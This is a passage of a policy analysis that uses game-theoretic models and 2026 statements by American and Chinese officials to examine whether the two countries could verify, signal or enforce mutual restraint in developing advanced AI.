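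Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. These three cases are substantial evidence because their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

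*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better sensors may not solve the problem, because small satellites and AI can extract more military intelligence from an inspection as well as more evidence of compliance.

### Could anyone verify limits on AI?

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly focus on computing power, since outsiders can at least see the data centres and count some of the chips. Daley examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something did not match. A more advanced method would use chips that can produce cryptographic proof of how their owner has used them, without revealing the details of the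 training.

Even such narrow records could reveal a lot. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. AI would make these inferences easier, and a rival could store the records and analyse them later with better systems.

Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Something similar happened in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and no scientific calculation could determine how much doubt was acceptable.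 The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

A limit on the computing power used for training may also stop working. If developers find more efficient methods, a training run below the limit could produce a system the agreement was supposed to prevent. Developers can also give a finished model new abilities without further training by letting it use more computing power while it works on a problem.

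Daley wants engineers to build systems that report compliance and nothing else, and that let the inspected state check what they recorded. Researchers have tried ways of minimising disclosure on six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Daley also recommends joint tests before governments commit to negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, but it took two decades.

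His circle is less of a threat to limits on things that rivals can already see. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival can use satellites to watch a huge data centre being built without learning anything new about what it does. A ceiling on data centre size would therefore resemble the interwar limits on large warships. It would be easier to verify than a ceiling on training runs, but would also stop harmless commercial work.

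None of these techniques would persuade a state that expected a lasting and decisive advantage, because it would have little reason to give its rival advance notice. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

### Gestures that only a sincere state would make

A state can also try to earn trust without waiting for inspectors. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd considers rivals that do not know whether the other would honour mutual restraint or exploit it. Promises don't settle the matter, because a state planning to exploit restraint would make them too. A state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, a gesture that requires too great a sacrifice to be worthwhile for a state planning to cheat.

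Suppose both states in the running example will race unless one first makes a gesture that convinces the other it will hold back. If the gesture worked, a sincere government that puts c at 3 would move from 3 points under mutual racing to 6 under mutual restraint, a gain of 3. A government that puts c at 1 and intends to race would move from 5 points to 7, a gain of 2. A gesture that lowers a government's score by 2.5 points is therefore worthwhile only for the sincere government.

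In general, a gesture can identify a sincere government only if the sacrifice it requires is between k and that government's c. Fear of dominance raises k, because an insincere government will give up more to appear sincere when it has more to gain from cheating. If k reached 3, no gesture could identify a government whose c was 3.

Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed far more missiles than the United States did. A year later he announced he would cut half a million troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

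For an AI power, the equivalent might be to open its own largest data centres to inspection first, or to postpone a training run that its rival had watched it prepare. Either way, the state would give up some of the lead it would need to bid for dominance. Extra money for safety research would be a weaker signal, because a state that was racing might benefit from the research too. And if the rival is considering a preventive attack, spending in advance does not work as a signal at all, as Patell and Guest found.

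Jervis suggested dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side risks much at once. He also thought a state could make its rival more willing to cooperate by making the rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since it would then have less to fear from waiting. But if a state's efforts to reassure its rival show that it badly wants cooperation, the rival can threaten to walk away unless it gets better terms.

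## What happens when the two governments fear different things?

In most examples so far, both states have had the same payoffs, but real governments may disagree about how dangerous a race is. Suppose an unworried state puts the catastrophe cost at 1 and a worried state puts it at 4. Racing improves either state's position by k = 2. The unworried state then has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the worried state has stag hunt payoffs. The unworried state's payoff comes first in each cell.

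| | Worried state restrains | Worried state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Unworried state restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 4 |
| **Unworried state races** | 7, 0 | 5, 2 |

The unworried state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The worried state would hold back if its rival did, but against a racing rival it gets 0 for holding back and 2 for racing, so it races too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both states would prefer mutual restraint.

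In this model the less worried government decides the outcome. More fear in the worried state would not change it, and neither would more trust, because that state is right to expect a race. Two governments that both put c at 2.1 could hold back together, but if one put it at 1.9 and the other at 100, both would race. Evidence that raised the unworried state's estimate from 1 to just above 2 would do more good than any increase in the worried state's estimate. The worried state could also pay its rival to hold back. If it could withhold the money from a rival that raced, a payment of 2 would give the unworried state 8 for restraint instead of 7 for racing alone, and would leave the worried state with 4 instead of 2.

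Unequal fear of the rival has the same effect. If both governments set c at 4 but one sets the value of second place at −10, that government's k is 5, and it will race no matter how much it fears the technology.

### When the worried state gives way

In the RAND model, the worried state follows its rival into the race because joining adds no danger. If a second project does add danger, the worried state may hold back. In the earlier example of independent risks, each racing project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The worried state would lose 40 in a disaster, which gives it harmony payoffs, and the unworried state would lose 10, which gives it prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The unworried state races and gets 7, its best outcome. The worried state gets 0 by holding back and −1.6 by joining, so it holds back. A worried state with chicken payoffs would also hold back.

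The table shows the equilibria for every pairing, leaving out those in which states choose at random.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Both race | Both race | Only the prisoner's dilemma state races | Only the prisoner's dilemma state races |
| **Stag hunt** | | Both restrain, or both race | None | Both restrain |
| **Chicken** | | | One races, either way round | Only the chicken state races |
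| **Harmony** | | | | Both restrain |

A stag hunt state wants to make the same choice as its rival, and a chicken state wants to make the opposite choice, so whatever the two choose, one of them will want to switch.

These pairings also give governments reasons to misrepresent their fears. In a stag hunt, a worried state gains if its rival knows it is worried. Against a rival with chicken payoffs, it does better to seem unafraid, because that rival will hold back if it expects the worried state to race.

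### Why a warning may not reassure

A government that puts c at 4 and k at 2 should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back too. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is unworried and will race regardless, a worried rival would have to be at least 71 per cent likely to hold back, since 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If the chance of an unworried rival is above 50 per cent, restraint is not justified even if a worried rival would be certain to hold back. Two worried governments could therefore race because each mistook the other for an unworried one, and each would then take the other's racing as proof that it was unworried.

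Public alarm may not correct the mistake, because an unworried state also has a reason to issue warnings it does not believe, to get its rival to slow down. In the first table, the unworried state gets 7 if its rival holds back and 5 if its rival races.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is worried, and a 90 per cent chance that a worried rival would issue a public warning.

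| Chance that an unworried rival would issue the same warning | Confidence that the rival is worried, after the warning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 86% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% |

If worried rivals always hold back, the warning is enough in the first two rows and barely enough in the third. In the last row, the warning has no effect.

Something like this happened in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called on AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. On 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*,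 Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that Beijing sees the idea of slowing down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

Amodei had made that reading easy by also saying he wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", to give them room to slow down safely. This may be a sincere plan for safety, but a trailing government would take it as a request to stay behind.

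It also might not matter to Beijing that Amodei runs a company and not a government. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, by treating the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

Two governments can fear catastrophe equally and still have different payoffs if one of them is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it would otherwise have little chance of winning.

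The earlier settings still apply, with a 15 per cent risk from racing (s = 0.85), W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but the leader is now ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale of capability. If both states pause, or both race, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time.

If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. Its chance of a safe win rises by 20.2 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 5.7 points, so racing is worthwhile if the harm from catastrophe, C, is below 20.2/5.7, or about 3.6. The leader can respond by racing too, which would raise its chance of a safe win by 12.6 points and the chance of catastrophe by another 9.3. It prefers to keep pausing if C is above about 1.4.

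| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Leader's payoffs | Laggard's payoffs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.6 to 16.4 | Harmony | Stag hunt | Both pause |
| Above 16.4 | Harmony | Harmony | Both pause |

If C is 2, the laggard gets 0.12 from a mutual pause and 0.21 from racing alone. The leader gets 0.88 from a mutual pause but only 0.51 if it pauses while the laggard races. A mutual pause is attractive to the leader, but for the laggard it mostly preserves the gap.

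With these settings, the case disappears if the lead is below about 0.13, because the leader then does better by racing than by pausing while its rival races. The case also depends on the race ending when somebody wins. If a losing project could still cause the catastrophe, as in the RAND model, the leader would race too.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states put the same value on C and leave differing beliefs to future work, but their thresholds give a rough answer for this lead. If the leader puts C at 1 and the laggard puts it at 5, both have stag hunt payoffs, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If the leader puts C at 5 and the laggard puts it at 1, the laggard races while the leader pauses.

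### What American officials have said and done

American leaders have talked mainly about losing to China. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump played down the need for such checks on 13 September 2026. He worried about giving up the American edge over China and said winning would help address the risks. In a post quoted by CBS News, he called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said rushing regulation into law would mean losing the race, which he called "a threat to every single American", and Senator Ted Cruz, who said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

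These remarks, like Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway, leave out the case in which both sides hold back. So they suggest that k is large, but we can't tell from them how it compares with c.

Trump has been less dismissive at other times. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said of the technology that "we have to be careful". (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) He told a reporter afterwards that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 4 December, however, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) said he did not share experts' fear that AI could escape control.

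When American officials mention danger from AI, they sometimes mean Chinese AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. If the administration believes this, Tan's "saviour premium" applies, and more fear of catastrophe could make officials keener to race.

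Congress is divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and other Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass safeguards. Beijing therefore has to guess what the next American government will fear, as well as what this one fears. Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

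American actions partly match this talk. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Barik reports in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that overseas data centres offering Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power will need American authorisation to receive certain chips. The rules also require licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The department's stated concerns include weapons development and cyber-espionage.

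The rules could have a large effect. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign computers could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The rules were due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

But by May the same department had approved the export or transfer of 879,868 of Nvidia's H200 chips and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had linked some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, to the Chinese military. An approval does not guarantee a sale, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. Still, a government that expected second place to mean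 subjugation would probably not have approved the sales unless it thought they would strengthen American industry, as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang argued, or that the older chips did not matter much.

Export controls are also weak evidence about which game Washington is playing. Suppose both states in the running example hold back, and controls raise one state's chance of coming first from 50 to 60 per cent. That state's payoff rises from 6 to 6.8, whether it puts c at 1 or at 4. Any government that prefers first place to second has a reason to slow its rival down, even if it would never race alone.

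### What Chinese officials have said and done

Chinese leaders have talked much more about losing control. According to CBS News, Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said in July that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. On 15 September the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards on AI "to prevent it from getting out of control", in the words of Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The ministry had complained of fear-mongering the day before.

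Chinese leaders have consistently called for human control of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. Foreign minister Wang Yi spoke similarly of human control in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), and so did Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. However, "human control" can mean preventing AI from escaping its makers, keeping soldiers in charge of weapons, or keeping officials in charge of companies.

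The two leaders did agree in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Bessent, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The agreement doesn't slow either side's AI development, and neither, so far, do the dialogue and incident channel that the leaders announced in September.

China's conduct shows some concern for safety but no willingness to slow down. The authorities published a third version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, and the government has been speeding up work on a general AI law. But Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, according to Roussel and colleagues.

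Advisers close to the government have defended this course. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports on a forum in Hong Kong at which Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with mandatory incident reporting.

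### Which payoffs does the evidence fit?

Taken at face value, the statements suggest that Washington has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and Beijing has stag hunt payoffs. Wang's account supports the claim about Washington. She told CBS News that the American government considers AI risky, but that its main concern about China is technological competition. With these payoffs, the model predicts that both countries will race. Neither government has stopped its country's companies from pushing ahead, which fits the prediction, but other pairs of payoffs also predict a race.

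| Washington's payoffs | Beijing's payoffs | How the record would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Washington races to win, and Beijing follows to protect itself |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Beijing's talk of control costs it nothing |
| Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Each races because it expects the other to |

The second row has a problem. If Beijing wanted only to catch up, it should have welcomed a proposal that American companies slow down. Its hostility makes more sense if it expected pressure to slow down too, which would have preserved the American lead. A country that is behind could object to that however much it feared losing control, so we can infer little from the objection about the size of Beijing's c.

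Subversion fits the record poorly. Under Subversion, the United States should be the one to pause if it is the leader, as Trump claims, but in 2026 its officials have spoken against slowing down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would race only if it put C below 1.4, meaning that it thought the harm from a catastrophe would be little greater than the benefit of a safe victory. Washington might see the danger that way. It might also think its lead is smaller, or that pausing would not stop a dangerous Chinese system.

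Observers can see, at most, how each government acts while its rival is pressing ahead. To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, they would need to know what each would do if it were sure the other was holding back, and neither has been in that position. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore, whom CBS News also quotes, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because each country speeds up "to avoid falling victim to the other", but that defensive motive would lead to a race in a stag hunt too.

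Whether both countries are racing in the model's sense is uncertain, because outsiders cannot easily measure how much safety a laboratory has given up for speed. Officials may also exaggerate their fear of China to win votes or budgets at home, or their fear of losing control of AI to influence rules abroad.

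## Can repeated dealings or a shared prize sustain restraint?

Two states that play the prisoner's dilemma once have no chance to punish cheating. If they play it repeatedly, a state that cheats can lose its rival's restraint in every later round. Suppose they faced the payoffs with c = 1 every year. A state that raced while its rival held back would get 7 that year instead of 6. If both then raced every year, each would get 5 instead of 6. The cheat would gain one point once and lose one point in every later year, so it would expect to end up worse off as long as the chance of playing another year was always better than even.

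The threat of punishment works only if neither state knows which round will be the last. If both know, both will race in that round, because no punishment can follow. Racing in the round before then brings no extra punishment, since the rival will race in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues set out both standard results, then point out that AGI arrives only once and ends the game. A state that cheats just before AGI arrives may win before its rival can respond.

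### RAND's repeated game

In the repeated model, both states choose in each round whether to race or restrain themselves. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, and they play another. If it does arrive, they get the payoffs of the one-shot game. Each state restrains itself until the other races, and then races in every later round.

Suppose for now that the states earn the same from AI in the meantime, whatever they choose. If both keep to restraint, each expects 6 when AGI arrives. A state that cheats faces two possibilities:

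- With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives before its rival reacts, and it gets 6 + k − c.
- With probability p, AGI does not arrive, both states race from then on, and it eventually gets 6 − c.

A state that cheats bears the danger c whether or not AGI comes at once, but it gains the advantage k only if AGI does come at once, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average payoff is therefore 6 − c + (1 − p)k, so restraint is better if c exceeds (1 − p)k. With k = 2 and c = 1, restraint can hold if p is above 0.5, even though the same payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma when the states play only once.

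Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the states need some trust. The method used for the stag hunt shows that a state should begin with restraint if it believes the probability that its rival will do the same is above (1 − p)k/c. At p = 0.9, this threshold is only 20 per cent.

A state's threat to race permanently if its rival races is partly believable, because a state facing a racing rival gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. But after a single lapse, both states would do better to forgive it and return to restraint, and a state that expects to be forgiven has less reason to hold back.

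The model also assumes that racing affects who builds AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If racing makes AGI arrive sooner, p should be the chance that AGI will not arrive while a state is cheating. In the example, the agreement would break down if racing cut this chance from 0.6 to 0.4.

### Cheating that nobody notices

If cheating goes unseen for m rounds, the cheater keeps its advantage for all of them. AGI arrives during that time with probability 1 − pᵐ, so restraint now requires c to exceed (1 − pᵐ)k. At p = 0.9, the expected advantage is 0.94 after six hidden rounds and 1.04 after seven, so with c = 1 restraint holds if cheating stays hidden for six rounds but fails at seven.

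| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Most hidden rounds restraint can survive, c = 1 | Most hidden rounds, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | None | 1 |

Agreements therefore weaken as AGI seems to get closer, even if neither government has become more hostile and the inspectors are as good as before. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed, which they list as a limitation of their model.

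This limitation is serious because a decline in p that both sides foresee could destroy an agreement long before AGI is near. Suppose both governments know that p will drop below 0.5 in round 20, so that both will race from then on. In round 19, a state will face a race in the next round even if it holds back. If it cheats, it gains k − c if AGI arrives immediately and loses nothing otherwise. Both therefore race in round 19 and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

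The agreement can survive if the governments are uncertain when AGI will arrive. Suppose that p is 0.9 and that after each round there is some chance that both governments will learn AGI is close and start to race. In the example, restraint survives if that chance is below 44 per cent.

An agreement can also weaken for a reason unrelated to how close AGI is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, 1.0 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get the race payoff. A 32 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although most attempts would still succeed.

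Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a follower that breaks it can catch up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower breaks the pause at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors then have less time to notice a violation, so they must monitor more closely, which costs more. After about 19 months, in Gan's example, the monitoring needed costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls to 11 months.

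Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is itself a decisive success. In the same calibration, a leader that paused for a full three years would still reach the most advanced AI first, because the follower advances slowly once it has nobody to learn from. The example therefore overstates the temptation to cheat, unless a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm.

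### What interim profits change

States and companies also earn money from AI before AGI arrives. At p = 0.9, they can expect nine more rounds of earnings. Suppose each state earns 0.1 more per round whenever it races. Mutual restraint then saves each state 1 point in danger but costs it 0.9 in lost profit, leaving a benefit of 0.1. A state can expect 0.2 from cheating, so the agreement fails. A long wait for AGI does not help in this case, because the lost profits keep adding up.

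Abraham and colleagues emphasise the opposite case, in which restraint is more profitable during the wait and a long wait makes cooperation easier. Restraint could be more profitable if much of the spending in a race only cancels out the rival's. In Gan's example, savings on development account for 0.6 of the 1.5 points that each country gains from cooperation. But faster development also produces better products to sell, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

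Two models of competing firms suggest that patience alone is not enough to sustain restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of punishment for past conduct does not stop firms from racing when the risk is low. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rivals' does. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if the others do. If the firms cannot observe one another reliably, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for another to give up.

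### Sharing the prize

A shared prize can reduce the temptation that remains in the last round. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan lets the follower receive a share φ of the value of a safe AGI. (He writes S.) The expected loss from catastrophe still cancels out, and leading is better than following if the value of AGI exceeds

I / [π(1 − 2φ)],

where I is the cost of deployment and π the chance that the system is safe. The table uses the earlier figures of I = 10, π = 0.6 and a catastrophe cost of 200 to each state.

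| Follower's share | Leading beats following if AGI is worth more than | Leader breaks even if AGI is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 150 |
| 25% | 33 | 200 |
| 40% | 83 | 250 |
| 45% | 167 | 273 |
| 49% | 833 | 294 |
| 50% | No value is large enough | 300 |

As the share approaches one half, the first threshold rises without limit. When the share reaches 47 per cent, the first threshold overtakes the second, and the "suicide region", in which states deploy at an expected loss, disappears. At exactly one half, the leader gets no more than the follower but alone pays for deployment, so each state would rather the other deployed first. This could delay even a safe system, though Tan regards some extra delay as a useful margin for error.

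A smaller transfer may be enough in the running example, where danger does count in the decision to start a race. If the winner must give the loser some of its prize, each point transferred lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1. This narrows the gap between them by 2 and reduces k by 0.5. A transfer of more than 2 points brings k below c = 1 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is then stable even in a known last round, so it no longer breaks down in earlier rounds because both sides expect a race in the last one.

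Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with verification for a similar reason. He expects inspections to calm the race while both states are far from AGI. But near the end of the race, an inspection that shows one state is about to succeed could panic the other into deploying an unsafe system first. A guaranteed share of the prize would give the trailing state less reason to do so.

A promise to share the prize is hard to guarantee. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty that redistributes the gains from AGI after it arrives, but a state with a decisive lead could ignore it. If the promised transfer is 3 points, the loser must think the winner is more than two-thirds likely to make it, or the expected transfer will be too small. If the lead is not decisive, the loser may be able to enforce the treaty, but it would also need the transfer less because second place is already fairly comfortable.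 A state might trust a stake it already holds, such as joint control of the largest data centres, more than a promised transfer.

### Deposits and sanctions

Tan also proposes making the leader pay for recklessness. Before deploying AGI, the leader would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader bears this cost, so it does not cancel out. He calculates that the liability should be twice the catastrophe cost to each state, because the leader ignores the harm to both when it compares leading with following. With a catastrophe cost of 200, the liability would be 400.

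Under Tan's formula, the leader loses this amount only if the system is unsafe, which has a 40 per cent chance in the example. But he writes that an uncertified leader loses its deposit whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule, a deposit of 160 would be enough. Tan accepts that either sum could be far more than a state could pay if the catastrophe were global. He thinks liability would work best for accidents that people survive, and that even a partial deposit would discourage some unsafe deployments.

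He assumes a regulator that can collect the money. No regulator has that power over the United States and China, though states do hold assets that others can seize. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Russia continued its war in Ukraine, which suggests that a government may accept a very large loss to pursue interests it considers more important.

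Sanctions also make racing less attractive. In the running example, a penalty of more than 1 point on a state that races alone turns the game into a stag hunt. If the penalty falls on every racer and exceeds 2 points, restraint is best whatever the rival does. But two racing states are unlikely to punish themselves, so other countries would have to impose the penalty.

A penalty must also arrive in time. Suppose a state that cheats is penalized only if its rival discovers the cheating before AGI arrives. With p = 0.9, if cheating stays hidden for ten rounds, a penalty of 0.9 points is enough to sustain restraint. If it stays hidden for twenty, the penalty must exceed 6 points, because the cheating state will probably have won before anyone can punish it. Sanctions already in force, such as American chip controls, deter a state only if it expects them to be lifted in return for restraint.

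### Pooled projects

If two states built AGI together and owned it equally, neither would gain by beating the other, and k would fall to zero. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such a change could matter among companies. Three competing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that set the best pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent.

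If the laboratories instead published every finding immediately, they would choose the slower pace themselves, because none could get ahead. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69 per cent if the risk from racing starts at 25 per cent. Both estimates are lower if Gan removes the contest after making each laboratory take into account the harm it does to the others.

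By contrast, the White House Accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 requires safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

States would find full sharing harder than companies would. Each state could use the joint project's discoveries in its own secret project, so they would still need inspections. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed.

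Pooling can also increase the danger if it speeds up development. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that arranges joint work and charges a fee for the extra risk. It finds that without the fee, cooperation that accelerates AGI raises the expected damage.

### Different remedies for different games

In a stag hunt, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, so repeated dealings help mainly by giving each side evidence of how the other behaves.

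In chicken, the threat to answer racing with racing may be empty, because a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting. Gan's example puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do, and it would become chicken if the second figure were above 53 per cent. The countries could instead agree that one that cheats must give way in later rounds. With the chicken payoffs used earlier, cheating would then bring 7 if AGI arrived at once and 3 otherwise, so restraint would hold if p were above 0.25. But the country that cheated might refuse to give way, especially if it had already committed to racing.

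A state considering preventive war fears what a rising rival will do once it is stronger, so future dealings are the source of the problem. Promising that state a share of the prize would help only if the rival could never take it back.

| Situation | What makes restraint reachable | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Repeated dealings with quick detection, a smaller gap between first and second place, or a penalty larger than the gain from racing alone | AGI arrives before the rival can respond, or the winner breaks its promise to share |
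| Stag hunt | Enough confidence that the rival will hold back, through inspections or costly signals | One state doubts the other, or wrongly thinks it is unafraid of the danger |
| Chicken | A penalty for racing alone, or an agreement that a cheat must later give way | A state commits itself to racing, or both expect the other to yield |
| Preventive war | A slower shift in power, a share the stronger state cannot take back, or defences that make its lead less dangerous | The weaker state expects to lose its chance to act before any guarantee takes effect |

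## Can rivals compete over markets and weapons while limiting a shared danger?

Two states that cannot agree to slow down AI in general might still agree to hold back from the most dangerous work while they keep competing to sell AI products and equip their armed forces.

Suppose that in ordinary competition, racing improves a state's position by k = 2 and brings an expected loss of c = 0.5, so both states race. For the most dangerous work, such as letting AI systems design much more powerful successors, suppose that k = 1 and c = 3. That game is a stag hunt, and a state will hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is above k/c, or 33 per cent. If each state had to make a single choice covering both kinds of work, k would be 3 and c would be 3.5, and the threshold would rise to 86 per cent. Separating the games makes it much easier to agree to hold back on the dangerous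 work, but the ordinary race continues.

The games are separate only if a state can avoid the dangerous work without falling behind in the ordinary competition. A system that is better at AI research will probably also be better at writing software and finding weaknesses in a rival's computers. Let s be the extra advantage in markets and weapons that a state gets by doing the dangerous work while its rival holds back. Racing then improves that state's position by k + s.

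| Extra advantage in markets and weapons (s) | Total gain from racing (k + s) | Confidence needed to hold back, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 83% |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | Even certainty is not enough |

An agreement can also shift the balance between the two states when both keep it. In the example, avoiding a race in dangerous work saves each state 3 points. If the agreement also shifts 1.5 points in ordinary competition from the leader to the follower, the leader gains only 1.5 points overall and the follower gains 4.5. If the shift is more than 3 points, the leader would rather race.

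Some connection between the games can help, because a state can punish cheating in one by withdrawing cooperation in the other. Suppose s = 1 and each state also gains 1 point from a trade deal that ends if either cheats on the dangerous work. The confidence needed then falls from 67 to 50 per cent. But a quarrel over trade could also end the safety agreement.

### Two features of the technology

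In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies to explain why states manage to limit some and not others. They emphasise *distinguishability*, which is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and *integration*, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Katzke and Futerman apply this work to AI, as does Daley.

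If outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they have to inspect more closely. When the technology is also widespread, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
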